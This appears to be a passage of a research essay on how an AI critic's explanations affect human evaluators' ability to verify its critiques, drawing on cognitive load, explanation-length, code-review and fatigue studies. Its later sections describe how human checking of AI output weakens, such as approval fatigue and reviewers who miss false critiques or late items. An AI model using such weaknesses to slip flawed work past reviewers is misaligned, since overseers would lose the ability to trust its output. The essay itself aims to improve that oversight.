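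The reversal appeared on the transfer test but not on the retention test. A typical retention question asked which method best captured the relationship between coffee and alertness in the demonstration. A typical transfer question asked what someone would score after two cups of coffee if they scored 70 after one and each cup raised performance by 4.56 points.

An evaluator's task is closer to the transfer question, because evaluators apply a critique's reasoning to a particular piece of work. The result also suggests that a small difference in preparation can change which explanation works best, because these "experts" had only read a fuller introduction.

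### Gaps that make readers think

A text can also hinder knowledgeable readers by leaving them nothing to work out. Coherence is how clearly a text connects its sentences to one another and to its overall point. A low-coherence version of the drug critique might read: "Patients counted as treated if they ever took the drug. Doctors started on day 30. The untreated death rate is too high." A more coherent version would add that patients who died before day 30 never had the chance to take the drug, so all their deaths were counted in the untreated group.

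In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara and colleagues (1996) proposed that readers who know the subject learn more from a less coherent science text, because they have to use their knowledge to fill the gaps. Readers who don't know the subject can't fill the gaps and need the connections spelled out. On this account, redundant text hinders experts by sparing them useful work, whereas Kalyuga attributes the harm to the extra work that the text causes.

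The evidence for McNamara's proposal is mixed. If gaps in a text make people think, they should improve readers' mental models more than their memory of what the text stated. Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, note that tests of readers' mental models had produced three different results. Sometimes coherence made no difference, sometimes knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text while others were unaffected, and sometimes the two groups did better with opposite versions. The 1996 research produced both the first and third results.

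Reading skill may explain some of the inconsistency. In a later experiment with 143 college students, among those who knew the subject, only the less skilled readers gained from a less coherent text. The skilled readers did better with the more coherent one, perhaps because they make connections between ideas even when the text doesn't require it. More recently, McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, found no overall effect of changing a text's coherence in their preliminary analyses, though an average can hide opposite effects in two groups.

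Deliberate gaps would be risky in a critique even if they helped students. A knowledgeable evaluator fills a gap with their own reason, which may be better than the critic's. Suppose a critic objects to the methodologically sound study, in which counting starts on day 30, and says only that its labelling inflates the untreated death rate. An epidemiologist could fill in the rest of the familiar argument, including early deaths that the study doesn't contain, and credit the critic with it.

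### Overload or boredom

Experts may also do worse with full explanations because they find them tedious. Kuldas, Satyen and colleagues (2014), in *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, note that experienced learners can find worked examples dull and unchallenging until they run into difficulty themselves. Learning and the Brain adds that heavy support may take away a knowledgeable student's sense of autonomy. Caring about the verdict should be enough to get an expert through a long critique if the problem is boredom, but not if it is overload.

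Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, compared cognitive load and motivation as explanations for the effect. In their experiment, 104 students spent about half an hour learning gradient descent, a mathematical method that looks for the best solution through many small improvements. None had experience of the subject, and the researchers used the teaching materials to turn a random half into relative "experts". Adding text to the animations improved novices' scores on both retention and transfer but lowered experts' scores on both. Differences in cognitive load fitted this pattern better than differences in overall motivation did.

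The result favours overload as the explanation but doesn't rule out motivation. One of the load measures partly overlapped with a measure of motivation, the students' ratings of how likely they were to succeed. Some overlap is unsurprising, since people who find a task hard also tend to expect to fail at it. Kalyuga thinks unnecessary load can discourage people and so strengthen the reversal, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

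### Where the reversal fails to appear

Most of the evidence comes from subjects with clear rules, such as mathematics and engineering, but work that needs an AI critic will often lack such clear rules. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, cite research on legal and clinical cases in which worked examples helped both novices and advanced learners. They suggest that skills in these fields take longer to acquire, so even advanced students can learn from an example.

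Their own experiment supports the same conclusion. Sixty-one physiotherapy students studied examples of how to choose electrical currents for treating patients with weak muscles or movement disorders. After each example, some studied a finished diagram of the relevant ideas, while others filled in the missing parts of an incomplete one. Both novices and advanced students solved new problems better after completing the diagrams themselves, which suggests that novices don't always need more support. However, prior ability did influence how the choice of activity affected students' grasp of the underlying principles.

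Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking pre-training*, found a similar exception with 136 university students. Some of the students got a glossary and diagrams of the key concepts before a set of problems. This lowered extraneous load even for those who already knew more, though the researchers had expected it to be redundant for them. Material before a task may be easier to skim than material mixed into it. If so, a critic could begin with a list of facts about the drug study without hindering an epidemiologist.

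A lack of clear rules can't be the whole reason, though, because interpreting Shakespeare has no clear rules either, and the experts on *Othello* showed a very large reversal. It probably matters more whether readers already know what the explanation says. The actors and academics had nothing to learn from a simplified paraphrase, whereas an advanced medical student can still learn from a difficult case.

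### When cross-checking is the job

All these experiments measured learning or comprehension, and cross-checking distracted from both. The experts on *Othello* lost marks partly because they were judging the notes but were later tested on the speech. But an evaluator's task is to judge the explanation. If the researchers had asked whether the notes were accurate, the experts' habit of comparing each line with their own reading would have helped. Two of them did find interpretations they disagreed with.

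A reader can also judge a case well despite remembering less of it than other readers do. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* mentions studies in which medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than seasoned practitioners did. That doesn't mean the students would make better diagnoses. So an explanation that lowers an expert's score on a test of learning might not change their verdicts, or might even improve them.

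But cross-checking helps only if evaluators compare the critique with the right source. The experts on *Othello* compared the notes with what they knew. An epidemiologist who did the same with the false critique of the sound study would miss the error, because the critique explains immortal time bias correctly in general and is wrong only about the facts of the study. The epidemiologist has to check those against the study itself.

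Expertise may make readers less likely to check a critique closely. Kalyuga describes people's tendency to save effort by relying on what they already know, which sometimes means applying familiar but wrong ideas. An epidemiologist might accept a critique just because they recognise the name of the error it describes. A newcomer can't take that shortcut, but also can't tell whether the general argument is sound.

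For an expert, then, a critic should leave out the general explanation and keep the facts. The epidemiologist already knows why a late start protects the treated group from early deaths, but not when this particular study began counting. A critique for that reader could be as short as this:

"The study has immortal time bias because it counts deaths from day 0, but treatment starts on day 30. All 200 deaths before day 30 fall in the untreated group of 600."

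That is 27 words, compared with 68 in the original six steps, and it still includes the number that distinguishes the flawed study from the sound one. We don't yet know whether epidemiologists would reach better verdicts with it. Researchers could test this by giving them short and full critiques, half of them false, and comparing their accuracy and how often they consulted the study.

### Choosing a version without knowing the reader

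An AI critic could give the short version first and let the evaluator open a fuller explanation under each sentence. The study of the Shakespeare notes suggested something similar for readers between novice and expert, but acknowledged that this only works if people know when they need help. Someone can follow the literal meaning of a speech without realising that they have missed the figurative one. Similarly, a newcomer could understand every word of the short critique and see no reason to open the rest.

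People are not very good at judging this for themselves. Gorbunova and colleagues note that novices may underestimate how complex a task is because they don't see everything it involves. Hu and colleagues (2025), in a meta-analysis of how accurately people monitor their own learning, found that even good learners aren't especially accurate. The problem they describe in these learners is underconfidence, which might lead capable evaluators to open every explanation and read the redundant text anyway.

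Reading order can also matter when readers choose it themselves. In an experiment with linked texts, people who knew little about the subject learned more if they picked each new section for its connection with the last one than if they picked whatever interested them. People who knew somewhat more did equally well either way. Each optional explanation in a critique should therefore open at the point in the argument where it belongs, so that a newcomer who opens them all reads a complete critique in the right order.

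A short test could replace some of this guesswork. Kalyuga observes that people fluent in a task typically skip intermediate steps. A trainer could tell evaluators that a study began treatment on day 30 and ask what they would check next. Someone who immediately asks where the early deaths were counted probably has the schema. But the question hints at the flaw, so an evaluator who gets it just before the critique may be readier to accept a false claim. It would be better to ask it days earlier, among questions about other errors.

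No such test works for a flaw nobody has seen before, and a single evaluator may be an expert on one step of a critique and a novice on the next. A statistician might need no help with the labelling of patients but a lot of help with how the drug works. The critic has to choose a default for these cases. If the averages from Tetzlaff's meta-analysis applied to critiques, and every evaluator were either a novice or an expert, the full version would be the better default when more than about 46% of readers were novices, because novices would gain 0.505 from it and experts would lose 0.428.

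Evaluators who need an AI critic will often be novices about the flaw, which favours giving them the full explanation. It may also hinder experts less than it would in the classroom, since some of their cross-checking is useful and they can skip text clearly marked as background. Showing the full explanation with an option to hide it therefore seems safer than hiding it and relying on novices to open it.

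The right default level of explanation can change within a session. An evaluator who has just worked through two critiques about immortal time bias no longer needs the full explanation of it in the third. The critic could shorten the general explanation each time the flaw recurs, but it would still have to give the facts of each new study in full.

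## When added detail stops helping verification

Novices usually need a fuller explanation than experts, but not necessarily the fullest one a critic can write. Every added sentence gives them more to read, follow and check. Some additions make a hard step easier, but others only take time or distract from the fact that determines the verdict.

### When splitting a step pays off

In a simple probability model, suppose an evaluator can reach a sound verdict only by following all k steps of a critique, and follows each step with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of following the whole critique is then p^k. For example, with invented numbers, an evaluator with a 95% chance of following each step would have about a 66% chance of following all of an eight-step critique and about a 36% chance of following all of a twenty-step one.

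A shorter critique is not always easier to follow, because squeezing the same argument into fewer steps makes each step harder. Suppose the evaluator follows a step with probability p, and the critic splits it into m smaller steps that the evaluator follows with probability q each. The split helps only if q^m is greater than p. Splitting a step at 0.60 into three at 0.90 raises the probability of following the whole step to 0.73, but splitting a step at 0.95 into three at 0.97 lowers it to 0.91.

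The table gives the break-even point, which is the probability that each smaller step must exceed for the split to help.

| Chance of following the original step | Split into 2 | Split into 3 | Split into 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If a reader already follows a step 95% of the time, splitting it into three sentences helps only if the chance of failure at each one is below about 1.7%, a third of the original 5%. That may be impossible, because people sometimes misread a number or lose concentration however simple the sentence is. If nobody follows any sentence more than 98% of the time, the chance of following all three is at most 0.98^3 = 0.94, which is lower than the original 95%.

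In the drug-study critique, step 5 gives the reported death rates of 25% and 50% without showing the calculations. A critic could replace it with three steps: the treated group's rate is 100/400, the untreated group's is (200 + 100)/600, and the 200 early deaths account for the difference. Suppose a novice follows each of the other five steps with probability 0.95, the original step 5 with probability 0.60, and each of its three replacements with probability 0.90. For an epidemiologist, suppose the corresponding probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.97.

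| Reader | Chance of following everything, step 5 as written | Chance of following everything, step 5 in three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 46% | 56% |
| Epidemiologist | 90% | 87% |

The same added detail helps one reader and slightly hinders the other. Three easy sums may not trip up an epidemiologist at all, but someone who skims redundant text might miss the one figure that matters.

### What the model leaves out

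The model unrealistically treats a reader's success at each step as independent of the others. Some readers know the field and follow nearly everything, while others get lost repeatedly. If half of all readers follow each step with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.91, the average is still 0.95. But about 48% of readers would then follow all twenty steps, compared with the model's 36%, because the failures are concentrated among the weaker readers. Failures also cluster within a single reading, since someone who misses step 3 of the drug critique will probably struggle with step 4. For a given average success rate, more readers will therefore follow all of a long critique than p^k suggests.

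Readers can also recover from a step they don't understand. Someone who doesn't see at step 3 why early deaths matter may work it out from step 4 and go back. An evaluator doesn't always need every step either, because a few facts about the drug study largely determine the verdict.

The model also applies mainly to correct critiques. An evaluator has to follow the whole argument to accept a critique for good reasons, but can reject a false one after finding a single broken step. More detail gives the evaluator more to search, but it can also expose the error. For example, a critic who wrote out the sums for the methodologically sound study would have to claim 200 early deaths that the study doesn't report.

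Finally, an evaluator who loses track of the argument can still guess. If half of all critiques are correct, and anyone who follows a critique completely judges it correctly (a generous assumption), an evaluator with probability f of following everything will be right (1 + f)/2 of the time. When f falls from 66% to 36%, accuracy falls only from 83% to 68%. Experiments that measure accuracy are therefore likely to find smaller effects than the model predicts.

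### Checking recommendations for aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues tested how the length of an explanation affects people checking it. They invented aliens with peculiar tastes in food and reactions to medicine, so that no participant could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a list of rules that supposedly explained an AI system's reasoning, and a recommendation. They had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the facts and the rules, which it did half the time.

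The researchers recruited 100 people online for each of six experiments and excluded those who failed the practice questions. Two of the experiments, one about food and one about medicine, varied the length of the list of rules between two, six and ten lines. Each added line slowed correct answers by 3.8 seconds in the food version and 3.3 seconds in the medicine version, so going from two lines to ten added about half a minute.

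Narayanan and colleagues concluded that these changes had little effect on accuracy, but they may have understated the effect of length. They report accuracy changes of −0.0116 per line for food and −0.0171 for medicine, and describe these figures as logistic regression weights. If so, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points as length increased from two lines to ten. But with about a thousand answers in each experiment, effects that small couldn't have produced the reported p-values of 0.004 and 0.0001. The p-values make sense if the figures are direct changes in the probability of a right answer, in which case accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for food and 14 for medicine.

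*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports a similar set of experiments with 900 recruits. Besides checking recommendations, participants had to predict them and to say whether changing one fact would make a difference. Here each added line cost only about a second, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. (The paper's text and its table disagree about whether the delay was significant in the medicine version.)

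The choice of participants may partly explain why accuracy held up better. After the practice questions and a few other exclusions, 41% of the recruits remained, compared with 75% in the 2018 experiments, so the people most likely to struggle with ten lines had probably already been excluded. In both sets of experiments, the researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so anyone who found a long list difficult could take more time.

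Many of the added lines were rules that readers could skip once they had found the relevant ones. The experiments on length therefore show the burden of searching through extra material more than the burden of following a longer argument.

Another comparison in both papers is closer to the break-even rule. Some lists defined a new term, for example by stating that an alien who was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and then used the term in a later rule. Others wrote out "coughing or checking the news" wherever it applied. Participants took longer when the term was defined, by 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 experiments and 8 to 13 seconds in the 2019 ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. The researchers had expected the definition to save time because it split one long line into two simpler ones.

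Splitting a line took extra time and brought no clear benefit. But "windy" is an odd name for coughing, and readers had to learn the definition and use it immediately. A meaningful term might work better in a critique that uses it many times, because the reader could treat it as a chunk.

### An apparent peak at medium length

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied ordinary AI-written prose. They gave 24 professionals 15 questions adapted from a standard critical thinking test, such as whether a statement relies on a particular assumption. Each question came with an analysis and a conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning. They divided the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups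 by length.

The table gives the estimated probability that a participant judged a response correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column averages the two estimates, which gives the expected accuracy if half of all responses were correct.

| Length | Response wrong | Response correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 (0.13–0.42) | 0.72 (0.53–0.85) | 0.48 |
| Medium | 0.54 (0.36–0.71) | 0.81 (0.72–0.88) | 0.68 |
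| Long | 0.31 (0.17–0.49) | 0.80 (0.54–0.93) | 0.55 |

By these estimates, participants given short responses were about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. They did noticeably better with medium responses, but only a little better than chance with long ones.

The intervals are too wide for much confidence in that peak. A rough calculation from them gives p = 0.02 for the difference between medium and short wrong responses, but p = 0.07 for that between medium and long ones. The apparent decline from medium to long could therefore be due to chance.

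The short, medium and long responses also answered different questions, rather than being versions of the same response. If the seven wrong responses were spread evenly across the three groups, each group had only two or three, so one unusually obvious mistake in the medium group could have created much of the peak. The statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, but with so few questions it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the question.

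The position of an error also affects how easily readers catch it. The reasoning pointed to the right answer and only the conclusion was wrong, so readers could catch the error by noticing the contradiction. Some did, and one remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A false critique is more likely to contain a wrong premise and a conclusion that follows from it, which leaves no contradiction to notice.

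The longest response was only 150 words, a little over twice the length of the six-step drug critique, so the experiment can't show where accuracy would peak for critiques several pages long. It also gives no reason to treat about 70 words as the ideal length.

### When an explanation draws attention away from a mistake

Added detail can make a mistake harder to notice even when the detail is accurate and relevant. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw the formula behind it, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example.

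The formula did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Only participants who saw the formula could have noticed this omission. Yet in the first two experiments, they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction. The published statistics imply effect sizes of about 0.2 and 0.3.

There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they knew about the model. This may have made them look harder at the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed half the participants a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people again corrected the price less when they saw the formula, with an effect size of nearly 0.4. People who saw the message corrected the price more, and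 seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information. That is possible, but they did not measure cognitive load. The formula in the fourth experiment used only two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, which most people should be able to hold in working memory. It may instead have drawn people's attention to itself and away from the apartment.

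Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already considered. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those with the formula could work it out accurately and so began with a price that was too high. But the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out this step, so this form of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

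Something similar could happen with the false critique of the sound drug study. A clear explanation of immortal time bias might distract the evaluator from checking when the study started follow-up. A prompt such as "Before you decide, check how many untreated patients died before day 30" could help. The critic should include it in every critique of this kind, because a critic that has misread a study won't know that its critique needs the prompt.

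The experiments on price prediction also suggest having evaluators look at the work before they read the critique. An evaluator could write down when counting starts and how many patients are in each group, then compare these notes with the critique. The third experiment supports this only weakly because it differed from the others in several ways.

### A proof with spoken commentary

*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) examines "e-Proofs", which add a lecturer's commentary to a mathematical proof. Alcock had designed them for her own course. Each one showed a complete proof on a series of screens, with arrows, boxes and greyed-out text to direct attention, and a short spoken explanation that students could replay. Students liked them, giving them an average rating of about 25.5 out of 32 in a survey.

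In the first of two studies, 49 mathematics undergraduates spent 15 minutes on an unfamiliar proof. Twenty-one of them, chosen at random, used the e-Proof, and the other 28 read the same proof on paper without commentary. The two groups scored about the same on a comprehension test straight afterwards. Two weeks later, the e-Proof group's average had fallen by 2.8 marks out of 18, compared with 1.3 marks for the paper group. Both groups had the same reduced time for the second test, so the shorter time can't explain that gap.

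The second study recorded the eye movements of 34 students as they read e-Proofs and ordinary proofs. Researchers often treat longer pauses of the eyes as a sign that a text is more demanding. The students' pauses averaged 301 milliseconds on ordinary proofs and 300 on e-Proofs while the commentary was playing, but 287 on e-Proofs when it was off. Roy and colleagues suggest that having explanations available made students rely less on their own thinking. But the difference is small, and students may have found the silent text easier because they had already heard it explained.

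The eye-movement study also found no significant differences in immediate comprehension. Students spent longest on mostly the same lines with or without the commentary, although the commentary increased the time they spent on some of those lines.

For an evaluator who gives a verdict at the end of the session, the lack of any immediate benefit matters more than the loss after two weeks. Neither study asked students whether a proof was valid. But if extra commentary doesn't improve immediate understanding of a correct proof, it seems unlikely to improve verdicts on a critique. By contrast, the self-explanation training described earlier did improve comprehension.

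### Evidence or more explanation

Fact-checking is closer to verification than learning a proof is, because people have to decide whether a claim is true. Fegert, Möller, Solopova and colleagues studied different ways for an AI fact-checker to explain its assessments. BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, reports that every kind of explanation made the system seem more useful, and that explanations in ordinary prose did the most to make it seem understandable. But explanations did not consistently make people more accurate, and sometimes made them overconfident. People also varied more in how they interpreted the prose explanations.

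Users often wanted more information, such as a source's credibility and publication date. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants likewise tried to work out how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had deliberately withheld the sources' identities. The paper concludes that evidence is central to how people judge information from an AI system and that it supports decisions when combined with explanations. Wanting more information doesn't prove that it would improve people's verdicts, but source details give a reader something to check, which another paragraph of reasoning may not.

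Earlier research also suggests that the purpose of detail matters more than the amount. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which very detailed explanations from a medical decision system increased trust but made people rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none didn't over-rely on the system, but they trusted it less. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a small qualitative study from 2013 in which more complete explanations helped people understand how a recommendation system worked. Detail can therefore help someone understand a system without helping them judge whether it is right in a given case.

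### Filling gaps, repeating and digressing

The table shows four sentences a critic might add to the drug critique.

| Added sentence | What it does | Likely value to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "The 600 untreated patients include the 200 who died before day 30." | Supplies a fact the argument depends on | High for everyone, because the sound study has no such deaths |
| "The untreated rate is (200 + 100)/600 = 50%." | Shows a calculation that step 5 leaves out | High for novices, lower for experts |
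| "In other words, early deaths could only count against the untreated group." | Repeats step 4 | Some for readers who missed step 4, little for others |
| "Epidemiologists have found this error in many published studies." | Digresses | None for the verdict, since it would be just as true in a false critique |

A critic can sort additions like these by asking whether the verdict might change if one were false. The verdict would change if the 600 patients did not include the early deaths, or if the sum did not come to 50%. The history of the error has no bearing on this study, so the critic can leave it out. Including it might even do harm by making the allegation sound more credible.

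Repetition is harder to judge. In the probability model, restating a point in different words gives the reader another chance to follow it. If readers have an independent 60% chance of following each version, they have an 84% chance of following at least one. If that chance is already 95%, restating the point adds less than 5 percentage points. The real benefit is likely to be smaller, because someone who lacks a necessary concept will probably miss both versions. Repetition also takes time to read and, like other redundant text, may hinder experts.

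If a critic repeats anything, it should be the hardest step, preferably with new information such as the actual sum. Step 2, which says when doctors gave the drug, needs no paraphrase, only a pointer to where in the study the evaluator can confirm the date.

Better presentation can also help without much extra text, as it apparently did when students checked AI solutions to arithmetic problems.

### A peak, a plateau or slower reading

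The experiments with aliens are good evidence that extra material slows people down. The evidence on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy seems to have fallen as explanations got longer in the 2018 experiments, but not in the 2019 ones. Accuracy peaked at medium length only in the study by Friedman and colleagues, which is too small to establish a peak.

It is still plausible that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. Some novices can't follow a critique that leaves out the sums, and one that spells out every trivial inference gives them more chances to get lost. But the best length would differ between readers, so their average accuracy could barely change with length. In the drug-study example, splitting step 5 raised the novice's chance of following everything by 10 percentage points and lowered the epidemiologist's by about 4. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average chance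 would rise by about 3 points, and accuracy, after allowing for lucky guesses, would rise by less than 2.

An experiment would need nearly 8,000 verdicts on each version of the critique to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small by the usual standards. With novices alone, about 1,200 per version would be enough. Friedman and colleagues collected 168 judgements of wrong responses across all three lengths. Small experiments that mix different kinds of reader may therefore find a plateau even if each reader has a clear peak.

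Until someone runs a larger experiment, critics have more reason to choose details carefully than to aim for a particular length. A sum or source the evaluator needs is probably worth the extra seconds, but a general lecture on the error probably isn't. Those seconds may matter more outside the laboratory, where people can't always slow down to stay accurate. The 2019 paper on alien recommendations predicts that under a time limit, effects on speed would become effects on accuracy.

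## Tiredness, time limits and dividing the work

An evaluator who has been reading critiques for three hours may judge the next one less well than the first. They may have less working memory or patience, or they may be hurrying because the session is nearly over. The cause matters because a rest might restore working memory, but it would leave someone short of time with even less of it.

### Does hard thinking use up working memory?

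Cognitive load theorists used to treat a person's working memory capacity as fixed, apart from the help that schemas give. In 2018 a group of them proposed that hard thinking temporarily reduces this capacity and that rest restores it, an effect they called working memory resource depletion. If they are right, an evaluator might be unable to follow a step at noon that they could have followed at nine that morning.

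The group tested the idea on primary-school children in Chengdu, China. Two classes each spent 15 minutes learning to add fractions. One class did this in a single lesson and took the tests immediately afterwards. The other spent five minutes a day on it for three days and took the tests on the fourth. In the working memory test, the children judged whether sums were correct while remembering the first digit of each one. The single-lesson class remembered 47% of the digits and scored 46% on fractions, compared with 78% and 75% for the other class.

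This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared two existing classes and had to exclude 31 of the 85 children, who had written the digits down. In a second experiment, two classes swapped schedules between one topic and the next, and 61 children gave usable results. The schedule had no significant effect on how many digits they remembered. In the first week, the class that learned in one lesson remembered more (62% compared with 51%). The only sign of depletion in the test scores was that children who had just had the single lesson were worse at recalling which sums were correct.

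Later experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory*, ran four experiments with 341 participants. They found depletion when people who knew little about a subject studied complex material, but not when more knowledgeable people studied it. These results suggest that a newcomer would tire sooner than a specialist reading the same critique. But Chan, Chen and Paas (2025), in *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion*, found no depletion in either of two experiments, one of which used complex material. They suggest that learners may already have had schemas that made the material easier. That is possible, but such after-the-fact explanations make cognitive load theory hard to test.

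A similar idea about self-control has held up poorly in large replications. According to the theory of ego depletion, self-control draws on a limited supply, so people who have just used it do worse on the next task that needs it. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) tested this on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and found an effect of d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a nonsignificant effect of d = 0.06. A third project, with 12 laboratories, found a significant effect of only d = 0.10. With an effect that size, the average rested person would outscore about 54% of depleted people.

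These projects tested self-control, so they don't refute the claim about working memory. But that claim rests on a few small experiments with a similar design, so the projects are a reason to be cautious about it. They also don't show that people never tire. The first task in such experiments usually takes minutes, while an evaluation session may take hours. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, so the tasks may not have tired most participants.

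### What code reviewers miss

In code review, programmers check one another's changes to a program before adopting them. This is closer to an evaluator's work than a fractions lesson is, although reviewers usually look for flaws themselves instead of judging flaws that others have reported.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) asked 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, to review one small change and two larger ones. The researchers had planted extra defects in the code. The developers took a median of 84 minutes, and 45 of them also completed a working memory test.

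Developers with greater working memory capacity were moderately better at finding "delocalized" defects, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining knowledge of several parts of the code. For other defects, capacity made almost no difference. This fits the idea that working memory matters most when a reader has to relate several things at once, as in step 5 of the drug-study critique. Baum and colleagues also concluded that people with average capacity can still be useful reviewers.

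The developers found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the large one. Tiredness may not be the reason, because a larger change also has more parts to relate to each other. The researchers also expected reviewers to work more efficiently if the code was in a helpful order, with related parts together and information given before it was needed. The results on order were inconclusive, perhaps because the study had fewer participants than planned.

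In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and colleagues tested whether reviewers miss more in whatever they see last. They gave 106 participants, mostly software developers, a code change with two planted defects, one in the first file and one in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the two files.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
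| A discount rule that left out one group of customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing command that led to the wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, but the two defects combined provide stronger evidence. Of the 50 participants who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file. If position made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Yet when Fregnan and colleagues asked participants about each defect, about three-quarters said its position had not affected whether they found it.

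Tiredness is only one possible reason. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that the participants also spent significantly less time on later files, so they may have been losing patience. Later files seem to get less attention in ordinary work too. In pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 GitHub projects, they attracted fewer comments, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). The order on the screen matters because many reviewers follow it. Bacchelli (2022) reports that more than half of reviews began with the file shown first, and that reviewers went to the next file in order in almost 40% of moves.

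If evaluators behave similarly, they will give the critique at the end of a session less attention than it deserves, and they won't notice. Giving each evaluator the critiques in a different order would at least prevent the same one from always coming last. The steps of a single critique usually can't be reordered, but the critic can put the facts that decide the verdict near the start.

### The one-hour rule

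Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 400 lines of code at a time, no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and for no more than an hour. The advice comes from a study of code reviews at the technology company Cisco, so the one-hour limit may not apply to evaluators reading technical critiques.

CMCrossroads' *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* derives the popular one-hour limit from the other two rules, that nobody should review more than 400 lines or go faster than 400 lines an hour. A review at both limits takes one hour. That calculation doesn't show that anyone's performance fell after 60 minutes. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, nevertheless told readers that effectiveness plummets after about an hour because "we get tired".

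The limit on lines is also open to question because the study measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, which can fall as changes get larger even if reviewers stay equally alert. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on every change and always finds four defects, the density is 20 in a change of 200 lines and 5 in a change of 800. AgileConnection's copy of the article gives much the same explanation, that reviewers don't want to spend weeks on a large change and so take less care over each file. Larger changes may also contain fewer defects per line, and in real code nobody knows how many a reviewer missed.

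It may still be sensible to take a break after an hour, but there is no good reason to assume that verdicts become unreliable at that point, or to convert 400 lines of code into a page count.

### Reviewing what an AI wrote

Recent writing on AI-generated code suggests another way a long session may go wrong. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often ask a person to approve their actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. This could happen even to someone who isn't tired, because a person who has approved thirty harmless requests has learned to expect the next one to be harmless too.

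Evaluators could fall into the same habit if nearly every critique they see is correct. Rest wouldn't fix this, but including some false critiques at unpredictable points might. Doing so would also show whether an evaluator's accuracy falls during the session.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which developers supervising AI agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. They recommend training people to recognise fatigue and having them take turns at the job. Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, similarly advises software engineers to set fixed periods for reviewing AI output and to alternate it with other work. These suggestions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is thin. Mitchell and colleagues' work is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and Garousi's is a column based on eight sources, seven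 of them blogs, posts and similar writing by practitioners.

### Coming back for a second session

People usually remember more when they spread the same amount of study over several sessions. Psychologists call this the spacing effect, and it seems to support dividing a long critique between two days.

The size of the benefit from spacing out practice depends on the task. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) combined 112 effect sizes from 63 studies and found an average of 0.46. The least rigorous studies averaged 1.22 and the others 0.40. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a smaller benefit for mathematics.

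| What people practised | Effect of spacing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mentally demanding tasks of average complexity | 0.42 | Donovan and Radosevich |
| Complex tasks with high mental and physical demands | 0.07 | Donovan and Radosevich |
| Mathematics, all studies | 0.28 | Murray and colleagues |
| Mathematics taught on its own | 0.43 | Murray and colleagues |
| Mathematics taught within a course | 0.24 | Murray and colleagues |

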